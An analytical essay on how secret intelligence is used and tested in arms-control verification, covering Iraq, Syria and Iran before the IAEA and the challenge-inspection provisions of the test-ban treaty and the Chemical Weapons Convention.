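The clearest breach that UNMOVIC established in those months came from Iraq's own declarations. Iraq had told the inspectors about a missile called the Al Samoud 2, which had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, beyond the Security Council's limit of 150. Missile experts from several countries studied Iraq's data for UNMOVIC and agreed unanimously that the missile could exceed the limit. Iraq disputed the ruling, then accepted it and began destroying the missiles under supervision. By the time the inspectors left, Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it had declared as deployed.

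This finding needed no secret information, and Iraq could dispute the calculations because it had supplied the numbers. A tip about a hidden missile would have led at best to the same kind of evidence, and only if the inspectors had found it.

Iraq's papers also raised questions that inspections could not answer. According to one air force document, Iraq dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but it had declared 19,500. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have miscounted, destroyed the bombs without keeping records, or hidden them.

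Blix said that the agent was "unaccounted for" and refused to say that it existed. The Council had required Iraq to produce the weapons or prove that they were gone, so its failure to explain the gap was a failure to cooperate but did not prove that it had a stockpile. In his *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003), delivered on 5 June after the invasion, Blix said that UNMOVIC had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, apart from the Al Samoud 2 missile. Banned items might still exist, he said, but it was wrong to conclude that something existed merely because nobody could account for it.

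Blix's caution looked weak to governments that were sure of their intelligence. Its drawback was that he would have said much the same thing if Iraq had been hiding anthrax well. American teams that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

### The Niger documents

The IAEA could assess one piece of intelligence on Iraq without visiting a site. The United States and Britain had alleged that Iraq was trying to buy uranium abroad, and the IAEA asked the American government for information. In February 2003 it received documents that appeared to show an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. According to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a foreign government had given the papers to the United States, which expressed concern about their veracity when it passed them on.

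To check the documents behind the uranium allegation, the agency obtained genuine letters from the government of Niger and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the documents, VOA reported. It also asked Iraq and Niger about the allegation. Warrick (2003), in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*, reported that independent experts had examined the documents as well.

On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* quotes his conclusion that "these specific allegations are unfounded". He did not say that Iraq had never sought uranium in Africa, and he offered to examine any new evidence. Four days later the CIA wrote that it did not dispute his conclusion.

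The IAEA could show that the Niger documents were forged only because it had the papers themselves. If the Americans had told it only that a reliable foreign service reported an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger, and had withheld the documents to protect that service, inspectors could have asked both countries about it. Both would have denied the deal whether or not it was real, so the allegation would have survived. Handing over only a summary protects the provider's source, but it also makes a forgery harder to detect.

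Once the papers were released, other intelligence services could see that the foreign government that first supplied them had passed on forgeries, or had failed to notice them. A service that expects such embarrassment has a reason to share summaries next time instead of the documents themselves.

UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told* reports that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme by 17 March, when its staff left Iraq. Iraq had not revived the programme. Inspectors could reach such a conclusion more confidently about nuclear weapons than about anthrax, because a nuclear programme needs large plants and leaves radioactive traces, while a few people can make a biological agent in an ordinary laboratory.

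### Syria: a tip after the bombing

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, in the desert of eastern Syria. Nobody had told the IAEA about the building beforehand, and the United States briefed the agency and the public only on 24 April 2008. American officials said the building had been a nearly finished reactor for making plutonium, and that North Korea had helped build it.

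By then Syria had removed the wreckage, levelled the ground and put up a new building on the site. ElBaradei complained that governments with such information had a duty to give it to the agency in time for inspectors to check it, and he criticised Israel for bombing first. If the agency had received the tip in the summer of 2007, inspectors could have asked to see the building while it stood, and Syria would have had to let them in or refuse. Israel and the United States presumably feared that Syria would delay its answer as long as possible and that the reactor would start up in the meantime.

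Syria agreed to one visit, in June 2008. Inspectors took soil and surface samples around the site, and laboratories found particles of chemically processed natural uranium in them. Syria had declared no such material and suggested that the particles had come from the Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely, because the particles' composition and shape did not match uranium munitions.

The particles were independent evidence that processed uranium had been present at a place where Syria said there had never been anything nuclear. They did not show that there had been a reactor, and the rubble that might have shown this was gone.

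Syria refused to let the inspectors return or visit three other places that a government had linked to the destroyed building. Satellite pictures showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at these places shortly after the agency asked to visit them. Syria said all the sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, as North Korea had said of its own sites in 1993.

Several specialists wanted the agency to demand a special inspection in Syria, as it had in North Korea. Arms Control Law quotes a 2009 article by James Acton, Mark Fitzpatrick and Pierre Goldschmidt, which urged the agency to make the demand and the Board to find Syria non-compliant if it refused. Olli Heinonen, who had run the agency's inspections, made a similar appeal in November 2010. The agency never made the demand, perhaps partly because North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty within five weeks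 of receiving one.

In May 2011 the agency reported to the Board, based on the information it had, that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It relied on the building's size and layout, the supply of cooling water, the uranium particles, satellite pictures and information from member states. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The Security Council discussed the case but took no action.

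Removing the secret information and checking what remains gives a less reassuring answer here than it did for North Korea. The agency would still have had some uranium particles, a pumping station, commercial pictures of a large square building and evidence that the government had cleaned up very quickly. That supports suspicion, probably strong suspicion. It is hard to say whether it supports "very likely", because the agency did not publish a separate assessment based only on what it had collected itself. Member states' information seems to have been a lead in 2008 and part of the evidence in 2011.

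Carlson writes that international bodies usually decide facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that a finding must be more likely true than false. "Very likely" is well above that standard. By using the phrase, the agency was also honest with the Board that it was not certain. The governors could decide for themselves what to do with the remaining doubt, and eleven of them abstained.

In 2024 Syria let inspectors take samples at the three related places. The agency told its Board in September 2025 that samples from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 said it had no information that could explain the particles, and it let inspectors return to the place in June 2025.

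Those particles considerably strengthen the 2011 finding, because they come from a site that was named in 2008 and that Syria then kept closed for 16 years. They cannot show when the uranium arrived or exactly what Syria used it for. Landscaping had not removed the uranium dust, which is extremely durable. If a state refuses access, a tip may still be worth keeping on file, since governments change and inspectors can sample the ground later.

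### When inspectors have nothing to show

The inspectors' clearest finding was that North Korea had refused to let them in. The Board ruled North Korea non-compliant 51 days after Blix's formal request, with only two members voting against. It ruled against Syria almost three years after the inspectors' only visit, and fewer than half of its members voted for the ruling. Alliances explain some of the difference. But members could check for themselves whether North Korea had admitted the inspectors, while on Syria they had to trust a judgement that partly depended on other governments' secrets.

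This creates a perverse incentive for a guilty state to clear a site before admitting inspectors. A state that refuses entry can be condemned for the refusal alone, but if it spends a few months clearing the site and then lets inspectors in, they may find only inconclusive traces. North Korea tried to hide its waste store with landscaping but was still caught, because someone had photographed the work and the plutonium it had declared was already evidence against it. Syria cleared its site before the agency knew there was anything to look for.

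An innocent state, by contrast, cannot use inspections to prove that it has no weapons. Even if it opens every site, as Iraq more or less did by February 2003, inspectors can say only that they have found nothing so far. Blix could not conclude from hundreds of empty sites that Iraq had no weapons, because the next tip might concern a site he had not visited. Governments that had already made up their minds could treat each empty building as a sign that Iraq had moved the weapons.

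## Iran: intelligence documents and the findings of the nuclear agency

The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in September 2005 and again in June 2025. Between those findings, the agency received two large collections of secret documents about Iranian work on nuclear weapons. A member state supplied the first and did not let the agency give Iran copies of some of the documents. Israeli agents took the second from a warehouse in Tehran. Iran often let inspectors in eventually, so the agency could check some of the information in the documents.

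### The finding of September 2005

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003. Over the following months they found particles of enriched uranium there and at a workshop in Tehran where Iran had denied using any nuclear material. That October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. It also admitted importing uranium, making uranium metal and extracting a little plutonium without telling the agency.

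The agency described these failures in a November 2003 report, and the Board based its ruling on that report almost two years later. The resolution found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" amounted to non-compliance. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists 22 votes for, 1 against and 12 abstentions. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which later imposed sanctions.

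The exiled opposition group's announcement was only a lead. By the time the Board voted, the agency had its own samples and Iran's admissions, so the finding did not depend on anything the group had said. The Board's later decisions about Iran rested on weaker evidence.

### The "alleged studies"

In 2005 the United States began showing agency officials documents that had reportedly left Iran on a laptop computer. The agency referred to the work described in them as the "alleged studies". Some papers concerned a small plant for making uranium tetrafluoride, a compound that can be turned into uranium metal or the gas used in enrichment. Others covered detonators and high explosives, including equipment for firing a charge in a 400-metre shaft from ten kilometres away. The documents also included designs for fitting a new payload, probably nuclear, into the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile.

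Inspectors could show Iranian officials some of this material, but the provider did not let them hand over copies of all of it. Iranian investigators might have been able to tell from a copy whose computer it came from. Iran called the documents forgeries and objected that anyone can alter an electronic file. But it accepted that some details, such as the names of people and organisations, were correct, and said that the work had civilian or conventional military purposes.

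The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, was uncomfortable with this. In 2009 the agency complained that the limits on what it could show Iran made detailed discussion harder, and asked the governments concerned to let it share more. It could not compel them to agree. A tribunal could respond to a provider's conditions by excluding the evidence or stopping the trial, but the agency was not conducting a trial.

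ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, published much of the case. In an annex to its report to the Board that November, the IAEA (2011) explained why it was concerned about "possible military dimensions" of Iran's programme and how it had checked the documents. They ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, videos and drawings. The material was technically consistent and contained the routine correspondence of a working programme. Agency staff had met the provider several times to ask about its forensic tests and sources.

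More than ten member states had also supplied information on matters such as purchases, travel and finances. The agency added satellite images, published papers and interviews it had gathered itself, including an interview with a leading member of the smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran. It found the information consistent in timing and technical content, and judged it credible overall.

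These checks tested whether the documents were consistent, and a forger would have found it very hard to invent a thousand consistent pages. But ten governments may not be ten independent sources, just as the unnamed states in a UN panel's report may not be. A smuggler can confirm what he sold without knowing what the buyer did with it. For a firmer answer, the agency needed to take samples at a place the documents described.

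The agency tried to check its information at Parchin, a military site where, according to that information, Iran had installed a large chamber for explosive tests. Iran refused access from early 2012 and carried out extensive work on the buildings and ground. In September 2015 Iranian technicians took samples there while the agency watched by camera. Laboratories found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material at the site. The agency reported that Iran's work on the site had seriously damaged its ability to find out what had happened there.

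The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued later. According to the conclusions reproduced in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the work "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies", apart from the acquisition of certain skills, and the agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The IAEA's own summary notes that the agency also had no credible indication that Iran had diverted nuclear material to this work.

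The agency could not have described a coordinated effort without the documents, so they had become evidence. But nobody had to make a binding finding based on them. Iran and six major powers had concluded a nuclear agreement in the summer of 2015, and the Board closed its consideration of the matter that December.

### The archive and four undeclared sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and carried off about half a tonne of paper and computer discs. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed part of the haul that April, and Iran dismissed it as fake. The agency now holds the whole archive, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. (They are critics of Iran's programme and were arguing for its referral to the Security Council.)

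That September, Netanyahu told the United Nations about a different building, a "clandestine nuclear warehouse" at a rug-cleaning plant, as CTV News' *Iran has amassed even more near weapons-grade uranium, UN watchdog says* recounts. The plant was in Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. The agency began monitoring the site with commercial satellite images but could not confirm the claim, so it did not approach Iran. In November the images showed workers scraping the ground. In January 2019 the agency asked Iran for an explanation, and in late February inspectors took samples, which contained processed uranium.

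In this first case the agency treated a politician's public accusation only as a lead. It waited until it had seen something itself, and Iran's clean-up gave it a reason to ask. It then went to the site and got a result that it could show to Iran.

The agency then asked Iran about three more places: Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, Varamin to the south-east of the city, and a site near Abadeh that the agency called "Marivan". To locate Marivan, its analysts matched photographs taken on the ground with commercial satellite pictures, using the distinctive shape of the mountains. Inspectors later visited Marivan and Varamin and compared the photographs of each site with what they saw there.

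Iran refused inspectors access to Marivan and Varamin in January 2020. The agency's Board called on Iran to cooperate that June, and on 26 August Iran and the agency issued a joint statement settling the matter. Inspectors visited Marivan the next day and Varamin a month later. They found processed uranium at both sites. The uranium at Marivan was depleted, meaning it contained less of the fissile isotope than natural uranium. Inspectors did not return to Lavisan-Shian because Iran had demolished every building there in 2003 and 2004, and the agency judged that another visit would be useless.

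In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment based on all the information the agency had. The IAEA gave its assessment in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The agency's own samples support its conclusions about some of the four sites much more strongly than its conclusions about others.

| Site | What the samples showed | What depends mainly on documents, photographs and other outside information |
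|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Several kinds of processed uranium, including particles enriched to as much as 18% | That containers from Varamin stood there until 2018 |
| Varamin | Processed natural uranium | That a pilot plant turned uranium ore into oxide there between 1999 and 2003 |
| Marivan | Depleted uranium | That Iran set off four full-scale implosion systems there in 2003, without nuclear material |
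| Lavisan-Shian | No samples taken in this investigation | That Iran made neutron sources from undeclared uranium metal and tested them on 15 February and 3 July 2003 |

An implosion system squeezes a bomb's core with explosives, and a neutron source starts the chain reaction at the right moment. The right-hand column therefore contains nearly everything that points to a weapon. Particles in the soil can show that someone processed uranium at Varamin, but not a date in July or the shape of an explosive charge.

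The photographs are stronger evidence than most intelligence because inspectors found the places they showed. But a genuine picture of a bunker does not show what the people outside it were testing. Iran said that the Marivan bunker had sheltered men who were disposing of old ammunition. The agency rejected this because the range was so large and open that the men could have protected themselves by standing further away. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on engineering judgement and is weaker evidence than a particle.

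The 2025 assessment also goes well beyond the agency's 2015 account. Full-scale explosive tests and a pilot uranium plant are hard to describe as feasibility studies, and in 2015 the agency found no credible indication that Iran had diverted nuclear material to weapons work. If the 2025 assessment is right, the Board closed the file in 2015 on the basis of an account that greatly understated what Iran had done.

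### Uranium with a fingerprint

One conclusion about Iran's past links the documents to the agency's own measurements. Between 1995 and 2000, a Tehran laboratory known as JHL secretly made uranium metal, which Iran declared only in 2003. Almost all of the metal came from one imported batch. That batch had an unusual proportion of uranium-236, an isotope almost absent from natural uranium, and a particular proportion of uranium-234.

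The laboratory's waste stayed under agency seal until March 2022, when Iran dissolved 302.7 kilograms of scrap and metal at its conversion plant in Isfahan. Inspectors analysed the solution and found less uranium-236 than they would expect from the laboratory's material, which showed that the tank also contained other uranium. They could then calculate how much had come from the laboratory.

In a hypothetical example, the tank holds 300 kilograms of uranium, and the proportion of uranium-236 is 90% of the expected level. That means 270 kilograms came from the laboratory and 30 kilograms from elsewhere. If Iran's records show that the laboratory sent 290 kilograms, 20 kilograms are missing.

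Iran said that the plant's tanks often held leftover material. That explains the extra uranium but not the shortfall. The agency found that the missing quantity was far too large to be a measuring error. Because of the seals, it traced the shortfall to Iran's 2003 declaration. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024 and withdrew the correction that October.

The agency had based all of these findings on its own measurements and Iran's paperwork. It also found particles with the same fingerprint at Turquzabad, the warehouse Netanyahu had named. Material from an undeclared experiment in the 1990s had therefore turned up where Iran said there had never been any nuclear activity.

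According to the IAEA's May 2025 report, the documents also include a detailed analysis of uranium metal that Iran was working on at Lavisan-Shian, and it resembles the analysis that Iran itself gave the agency after 2003 for the laboratory's metal. A forger would have needed Iran's figures, which were in confidential files. The agency estimated that about ten kilograms of undeclared metal had been available at Lavisan-Shian, and the shortfall suggests that Iran had more. This does not prove that the two explosions took place, but it makes the rest of the documents considerably easier to believe.

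A sample explains little on its own. The enriched particles at Turquzabad are as real as the others, but the agency has no assessment of where they came from.

### The finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), cites Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, and that the agency's inability to confirm the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. DW reported 19 votes in favour, three against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstentions, with two members not voting.

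Iran's breach was therefore a failure to answer and cooperate, much like North Korea's in 1993. Even without the documents supplied to the agency, the uranium particles, the missing material, the demolished buildings and Iran's unsatisfactory replies would still support the finding of a breach. The Board's list of urgent demands starts with an explanation for the uranium particles that the agency's own sampling found at two locations.

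The resolution's opening paragraphs would lose more without the documents. In them, the Board noted with concern the agency's conclusion that the sites had belonged to "an undeclared, structured programme" until the early 2000s. That conclusion depends on the documents, as does the inclusion of Lavisan-Shian among the places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material. The agency attributes most of its conclusions to an evaluation of "all safeguards-relevant information", so readers can't easily tell which ones depend on the documents. When a UN sanctions panel writes "according to a Member State", readers can at least see which sentence to treat with caution.

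A finding of non-cooperation can also rest on a forged document. If inspectors ask about a document and the state says it is forged, they can find that answer inadequate and treat it as the breach. A state that really was the victim of a forgery could do little except repeat its denial. Iran's case is different because the agency found uranium at three of the places it asked about, and Iran's explanations for it kept failing. Iran first said that Turquzabad was a scrapyard that might have received old equipment from a uranium plant, but the particles lacked impurities common at that plant.

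The day after the vote, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. By November 2025, Iran had let inspectors back into undamaged plants but not the bombed ones, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported. The United States and Israel began further attacks on 28 February 2026, according to the IAEA (2026).

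In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and names Russia, China and Niger as the opponents. The referral concerns the 2025 finding and a June 2026 resolution that called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Before the 2025 strikes the agency had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* reported that by mid-2026 inspectors had been unable to check it for nearly a year. This newer dispute doesn't depend on secret documents, because Iran had declared the material before the strikes and is openly keeping inspectors out.

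Russia and China can veto any new sanctions resolution in the Security Council. The four sites remain unexplained, and inspectors are unlikely to take new samples there soon because they are shut out of so much else.

### Fabrication, sabotage and "face value"

Iran argues that its enemies supplied false evidence against it. When the May 2025 report appeared, Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation complained of "fabricated information provided by Israel", according to IRNA's *Tehran* (2025). In an earlier statement carried by IRNA (2024), Iran said the agency's assessment of Marivan should not depend on "unreliable information and unauthentic documents".

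Iran can reasonably complain about Israel's motive. Israel stole the archive, had no seat on the agency's Board, and was preparing to bomb Iran. It could have handed over only the damaging pages, so it matters that Albright and colleagues say the agency has the whole archive. But the agency still has to rely on Israel's account of what the whole archive contains.

Iran's complaint doesn't apply to the uranium particles, so Iran changed its argument and suggested that saboteurs had planted them. On 28 May 2025, three days before the agency's report, Iranian officials presented the results of an intelligence investigation. They described a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, working with citizens of at least three named countries to discredit Iran. As proof they offered Persian official papers, material from Western media and the printed text of two emails.

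Here Iran was itself providing intelligence, and the agency treated it with the scepticism that Iran wanted it to show towards Israel. The agency asked for evidence of sabotage at Turquzabad, which had security cameras. Iran had earlier said that workers installed the cameras only after Netanyahu's speech on 27 September 2018, but photographs, some from Iranian media, showed cameras there before that date. The agency told Iran that its uncorroborated account was not enough to change the assessment. Any saboteurs would also have needed uranium with the laboratory's fingerprint, either from the laboratory itself or from the same foreign stock.

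Russia's objection is broader. Its diplomats have complained for more than a decade that intelligence increasingly drives the agency's inspections, so that inspectors pursue the countries that states with large intelligence services dislike. Amano answered a version of this charge in October 2018, days after Netanyahu's speech, by saying that the agency uses all relevant information but does not take any of it "at face value". His staff's handling of Turquzabad supports his claim.

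Russia is right that the agency can test every lead rigorously and still investigate only some countries. If Israel supplies excellent leads on Iran and nobody supplies any on a country friendly to the major powers, the agency may end up investigating only Iran. The remedy would presumably be for more governments to supply leads, including Russia, which has its own satellites and spies.

Russia has pressed for a formal procedure in which the agency discloses the sources of outside information and the accused state can respond in public. Disclosing the sources would probably end the supply, since few intelligence services would let the agency name them or their agents. In 2009 ElBaradei asked only for the providers' permission to show Iran more of the content, and a state can often respond to a document without knowing who stole it.

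In practice the agency has moved towards ElBaradei's position. When it questioned Iran in 2019, it shared detailed information behind its questions, including photographs of Marivan. A written rule could make such disclosure a condition of accepting the material, so that no conclusion went to the Board unless the accused state had seen the substance of the evidence for it. The rule could also require the agency to mark which conclusions would still hold without outside information. The drawback is that early disclosure can give a state time to clean up a site. Workers began demolishing buildings at Marivan immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad.

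Providers of intelligence have another reason to hesitate, which is that their files may not be safe with the agency. In its May 2025 report, the agency said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's own highly confidential documents. Albright and colleagues say that these included questions inspectors were planning to ask.

### Governors who already know

On paper, the Board based its 2025 finding entirely on the agency's record. The resolution refers throughout to the Director General's report and does not mention intelligence from any government. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), one of the sponsors told the Board that the report "speaks for itself".

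The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, and all four have intelligence services that have studied Iran for decades. Their governors already had views on what Iran had done before they read the agency's report. The United States had supplied the laptop documents twenty years earlier. When the agency concludes, partly from such material, that Iran had a structured programme, officials in Washington can mistake their own information for independent confirmation.

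A judge who knows something about the accused from outside the trial is expected to stand down. If the Board applied that rule, it would lose the members that understand the subject best and many of the governments that finance and equip the inspectors. States designed the Board as a political body, and its members vote as their governments instruct. Governors have no duty to explain their votes or to disregard what they learned in briefings.

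So we cannot say that the Board decides on the agency's record alone. But a member with no intelligence of its own could have voted for the 2025 finding on the basis of that record. It could read there that inspectors had found uranium at sites Iran had not declared, that Iran's explanations contradicted the evidence, and that uranium was missing from Iran's books, without taking a view on the explosions of 2003. Eleven members still abstained. Governors need not give reasons, so the record does not show whether they doubted the evidence, disliked the sponsors or feared what would follow.

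## Test-ban and chemical weapons treaties: secret information as grounds for an inspection

Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who worked at the IAEA during its Iranian inquiry, later criticised how it received intelligence. By their account, a government usually gave its material to an aide of the Director General or to the head of inspections, or held a closed briefing at its embassy. The agency had no set procedure for sharing the material with the accused state or the Board. Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes their advice to borrow from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under both treaties, a government that wants another country inspected takes its case to a council of member states, and the accused government can reply.

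### Grounds for a test-ban inspection

The 1996 test-ban treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, but it is not in force. It takes effect only once all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. So no government has been able to request an inspection under it, and nobody knows how its rules would work in a real dispute.

Article IV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) provides for a worldwide network of stations that detect earth tremors, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material. Every member state may see the data. States also have their own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception, which are called national technical means, and they usually keep the results to themselves. Under paragraph 37, a state may base its request for an inspection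 on the network's data, on "any relevant technical information obtained by national technical means of verification", or on both.

A secret satellite picture could therefore be enough to start the process, even if no station recorded anything. The word "technical" seems to rule out an informant's report, but the informant could still supply a lead. If an official told a foreign intelligence service which mountain to watch, the service could photograph it and base the request on the photographs.

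The state must also have used its technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", which paragraph 5 says include respect for sovereignty. A satellite, or a seismometer in a neighbouring country, would normally meet this condition. A sensor that agents had buried beside the test site, or papers stolen from a warehouse, like the Iranian archive, probably would not. Article IV does not assign anyone to investigate how a state obtained its information, so the condition would probably matter only if Council members raised it before voting.

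The treaty does not list national technical means among the parts of its verification system. *Article IV*, an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website, explains that states may use them anyway. Paragraph 6 forbids members to interfere with them.

### Thirty votes in four days

Suppose a government requests an inspection at noon on a Monday. The request goes to the treaty organisation's Director-General and its 51-member Executive Council. The accused state receives it within six hours and has 72 hours to reply once the Director-General asks for an explanation. The Council must vote by noon on Friday, and approval requires at least 30 votes in favour. If the Council approves the inspection, inspectors must arrive by noon on Sunday. The deadlines are tight because aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases fade within weeks of an underground explosion.

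The accusing and accused governments may both speak in the test-ban Council but not vote, whereas the accuser could vote on a sanctions committee or the nuclear agency's Board. The accuser's allies can still vote in the Council, and they may have seen the same pictures in their own capitals.

Inspectors may stay for 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70. They report what they did, what they found and how much access they had, but do not rule on whether the state broke the treaty. The accused state gets 48 hours to comment on the draft. The Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the state does not correct the problem, the conference of all members can suspend its rights, and in serious cases recommend collective measures against it.

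Secret information can still influence the finding. Along with the inspectors' report, the Council receives the assessments of the accusing and accused states and anything else the Director-General considers relevant. Article IV does not require Council members to disregard the pictures that persuaded them to approve the inspection. If inspectors drill into the mountain and the results are ambiguous, a member could vote to find a breach because of the pictures. Unlike the Yugoslavia tribunal's Rule 70, the test-ban treaty restricts what a state may use to request an inspection but hardly restricts what the Council may use to reach a finding.

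### Challenge inspections

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit plants that states have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Under Article IX, a member can also demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The request must include "all appropriate information on the basis of which a concern has arisen" (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). This is broader than the test-ban wording because the information need not be technical. An informant's report might be enough, and the word "appropriate" presumably lets the accusing state leave out details that would expose the informant.

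The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31, to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in the decision.

The inspectors gather facts in the country, and the Council later decides whether there was a breach. The accusing state and the accused state both have a right to take part in that review.

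Many suspected sites hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the convention provides for managed access, in which the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors may see. Under the rules in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to whether listed chemicals and their breakdown products are present. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of visiting them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

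In return, the accused state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. If it has put a sheet over a radar set, it might lift one corner or let inspectors look in from the doorway. No national of the accusing state may serve on the team, which makes the inspection less useful for spying. The accusing state may send an observer only if the accused state agrees.

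Managed access takes time to negotiate. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, and it may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. If it uses all of that time, it has at least five days to remove evidence. Inspectors can record the vehicles leaving the site and check their loads, but they may not search departing staff or their private cars. Five days might be enough to clean a small laboratory and take the notebooks home, though it would not have been enough for Syria to remove the wreckage at Dair Alzour and put up a new building.

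### Why no state has demanded one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW has rehearsed them. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the longer states wait, the more political and media attention the first inspection will attract, and the more an inconclusive result would damage the procedure's reputation.

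The accuser also takes a risk, because it has to make the accusation openly and reveal at least some of what it knows. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will say the accusation was a lie. A government can avoid this by briefing journalists or imposing its own sanctions instead.

The chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 was an obvious occasion for a challenge inspection. A week later, on 14 April, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites in response. Greengarden (2019), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and doubts that one of the targets was well chosen. Russia, Syria's protector, could not have vetoed the inspection, and the 31 votes needed to block it would have been very hard to find. But Syria could have turned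 the inspectors away, as it had turned away the nuclear agency's.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. They report that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron, and they suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual monitoring data trigger inspections automatically. Their explanation fits Syria, but they do not say how many cases it rests on. It also can't fully explain why the chemical weapons procedure has gone unused, because nobody has used it against a state without a patron either.

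They also found that 47.4% of multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution, against 4.9% of two-party treaties. Article IV, paragraph 6 of the test-ban treaty forbids interference with national technical means, and that treaty is open to every state. This casts doubt on their report that all ten such clauses in their data come from two-party treaties. The database may leave out agreements that, like this one, have not taken effect.

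### Naming the attackers in Syria

States set up special bodies to investigate Syria instead of demanding a challenge inspection. An OPCW fact-finding mission determined whether chemical weapons had been used. A joint body of the OPCW and the UN named those responsible in six cases before its mandate lapsed. In June 2018 the conference of OPCW members told the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators in the remaining cases, and the staff created the Investigation and Identification Team. Governments could help this team without demanding an inspection themselves, and 16 did.

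The team had 33 incidents to choose from and started with three at the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In its first report (OPCW, 2020), it concluded that a Syrian air force Su-22 dropped a sarin bomb there on 24 March, that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital on 25 March, and that another sarin bomb followed on 30 March. Sarin is a nerve agent that can kill within minutes. The three attacks together affected at least 106 people.

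The team reached these conclusions on "reasonable grounds", which it defined as information sufficient and reliable enough for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that someone was involved. It likened this to reasonable suspicion and noted that the International Criminal Court applies similar words when it issues an arrest warrant. The standard is generally lower than the balance of probabilities, which Carlson describes as usual for international bodies. The team said it could not convict anyone or make a final finding that Syria had broken the convention. Even so, it described its conclusions as the only ones it could reasonably reach, a stronger claim than its standard required.

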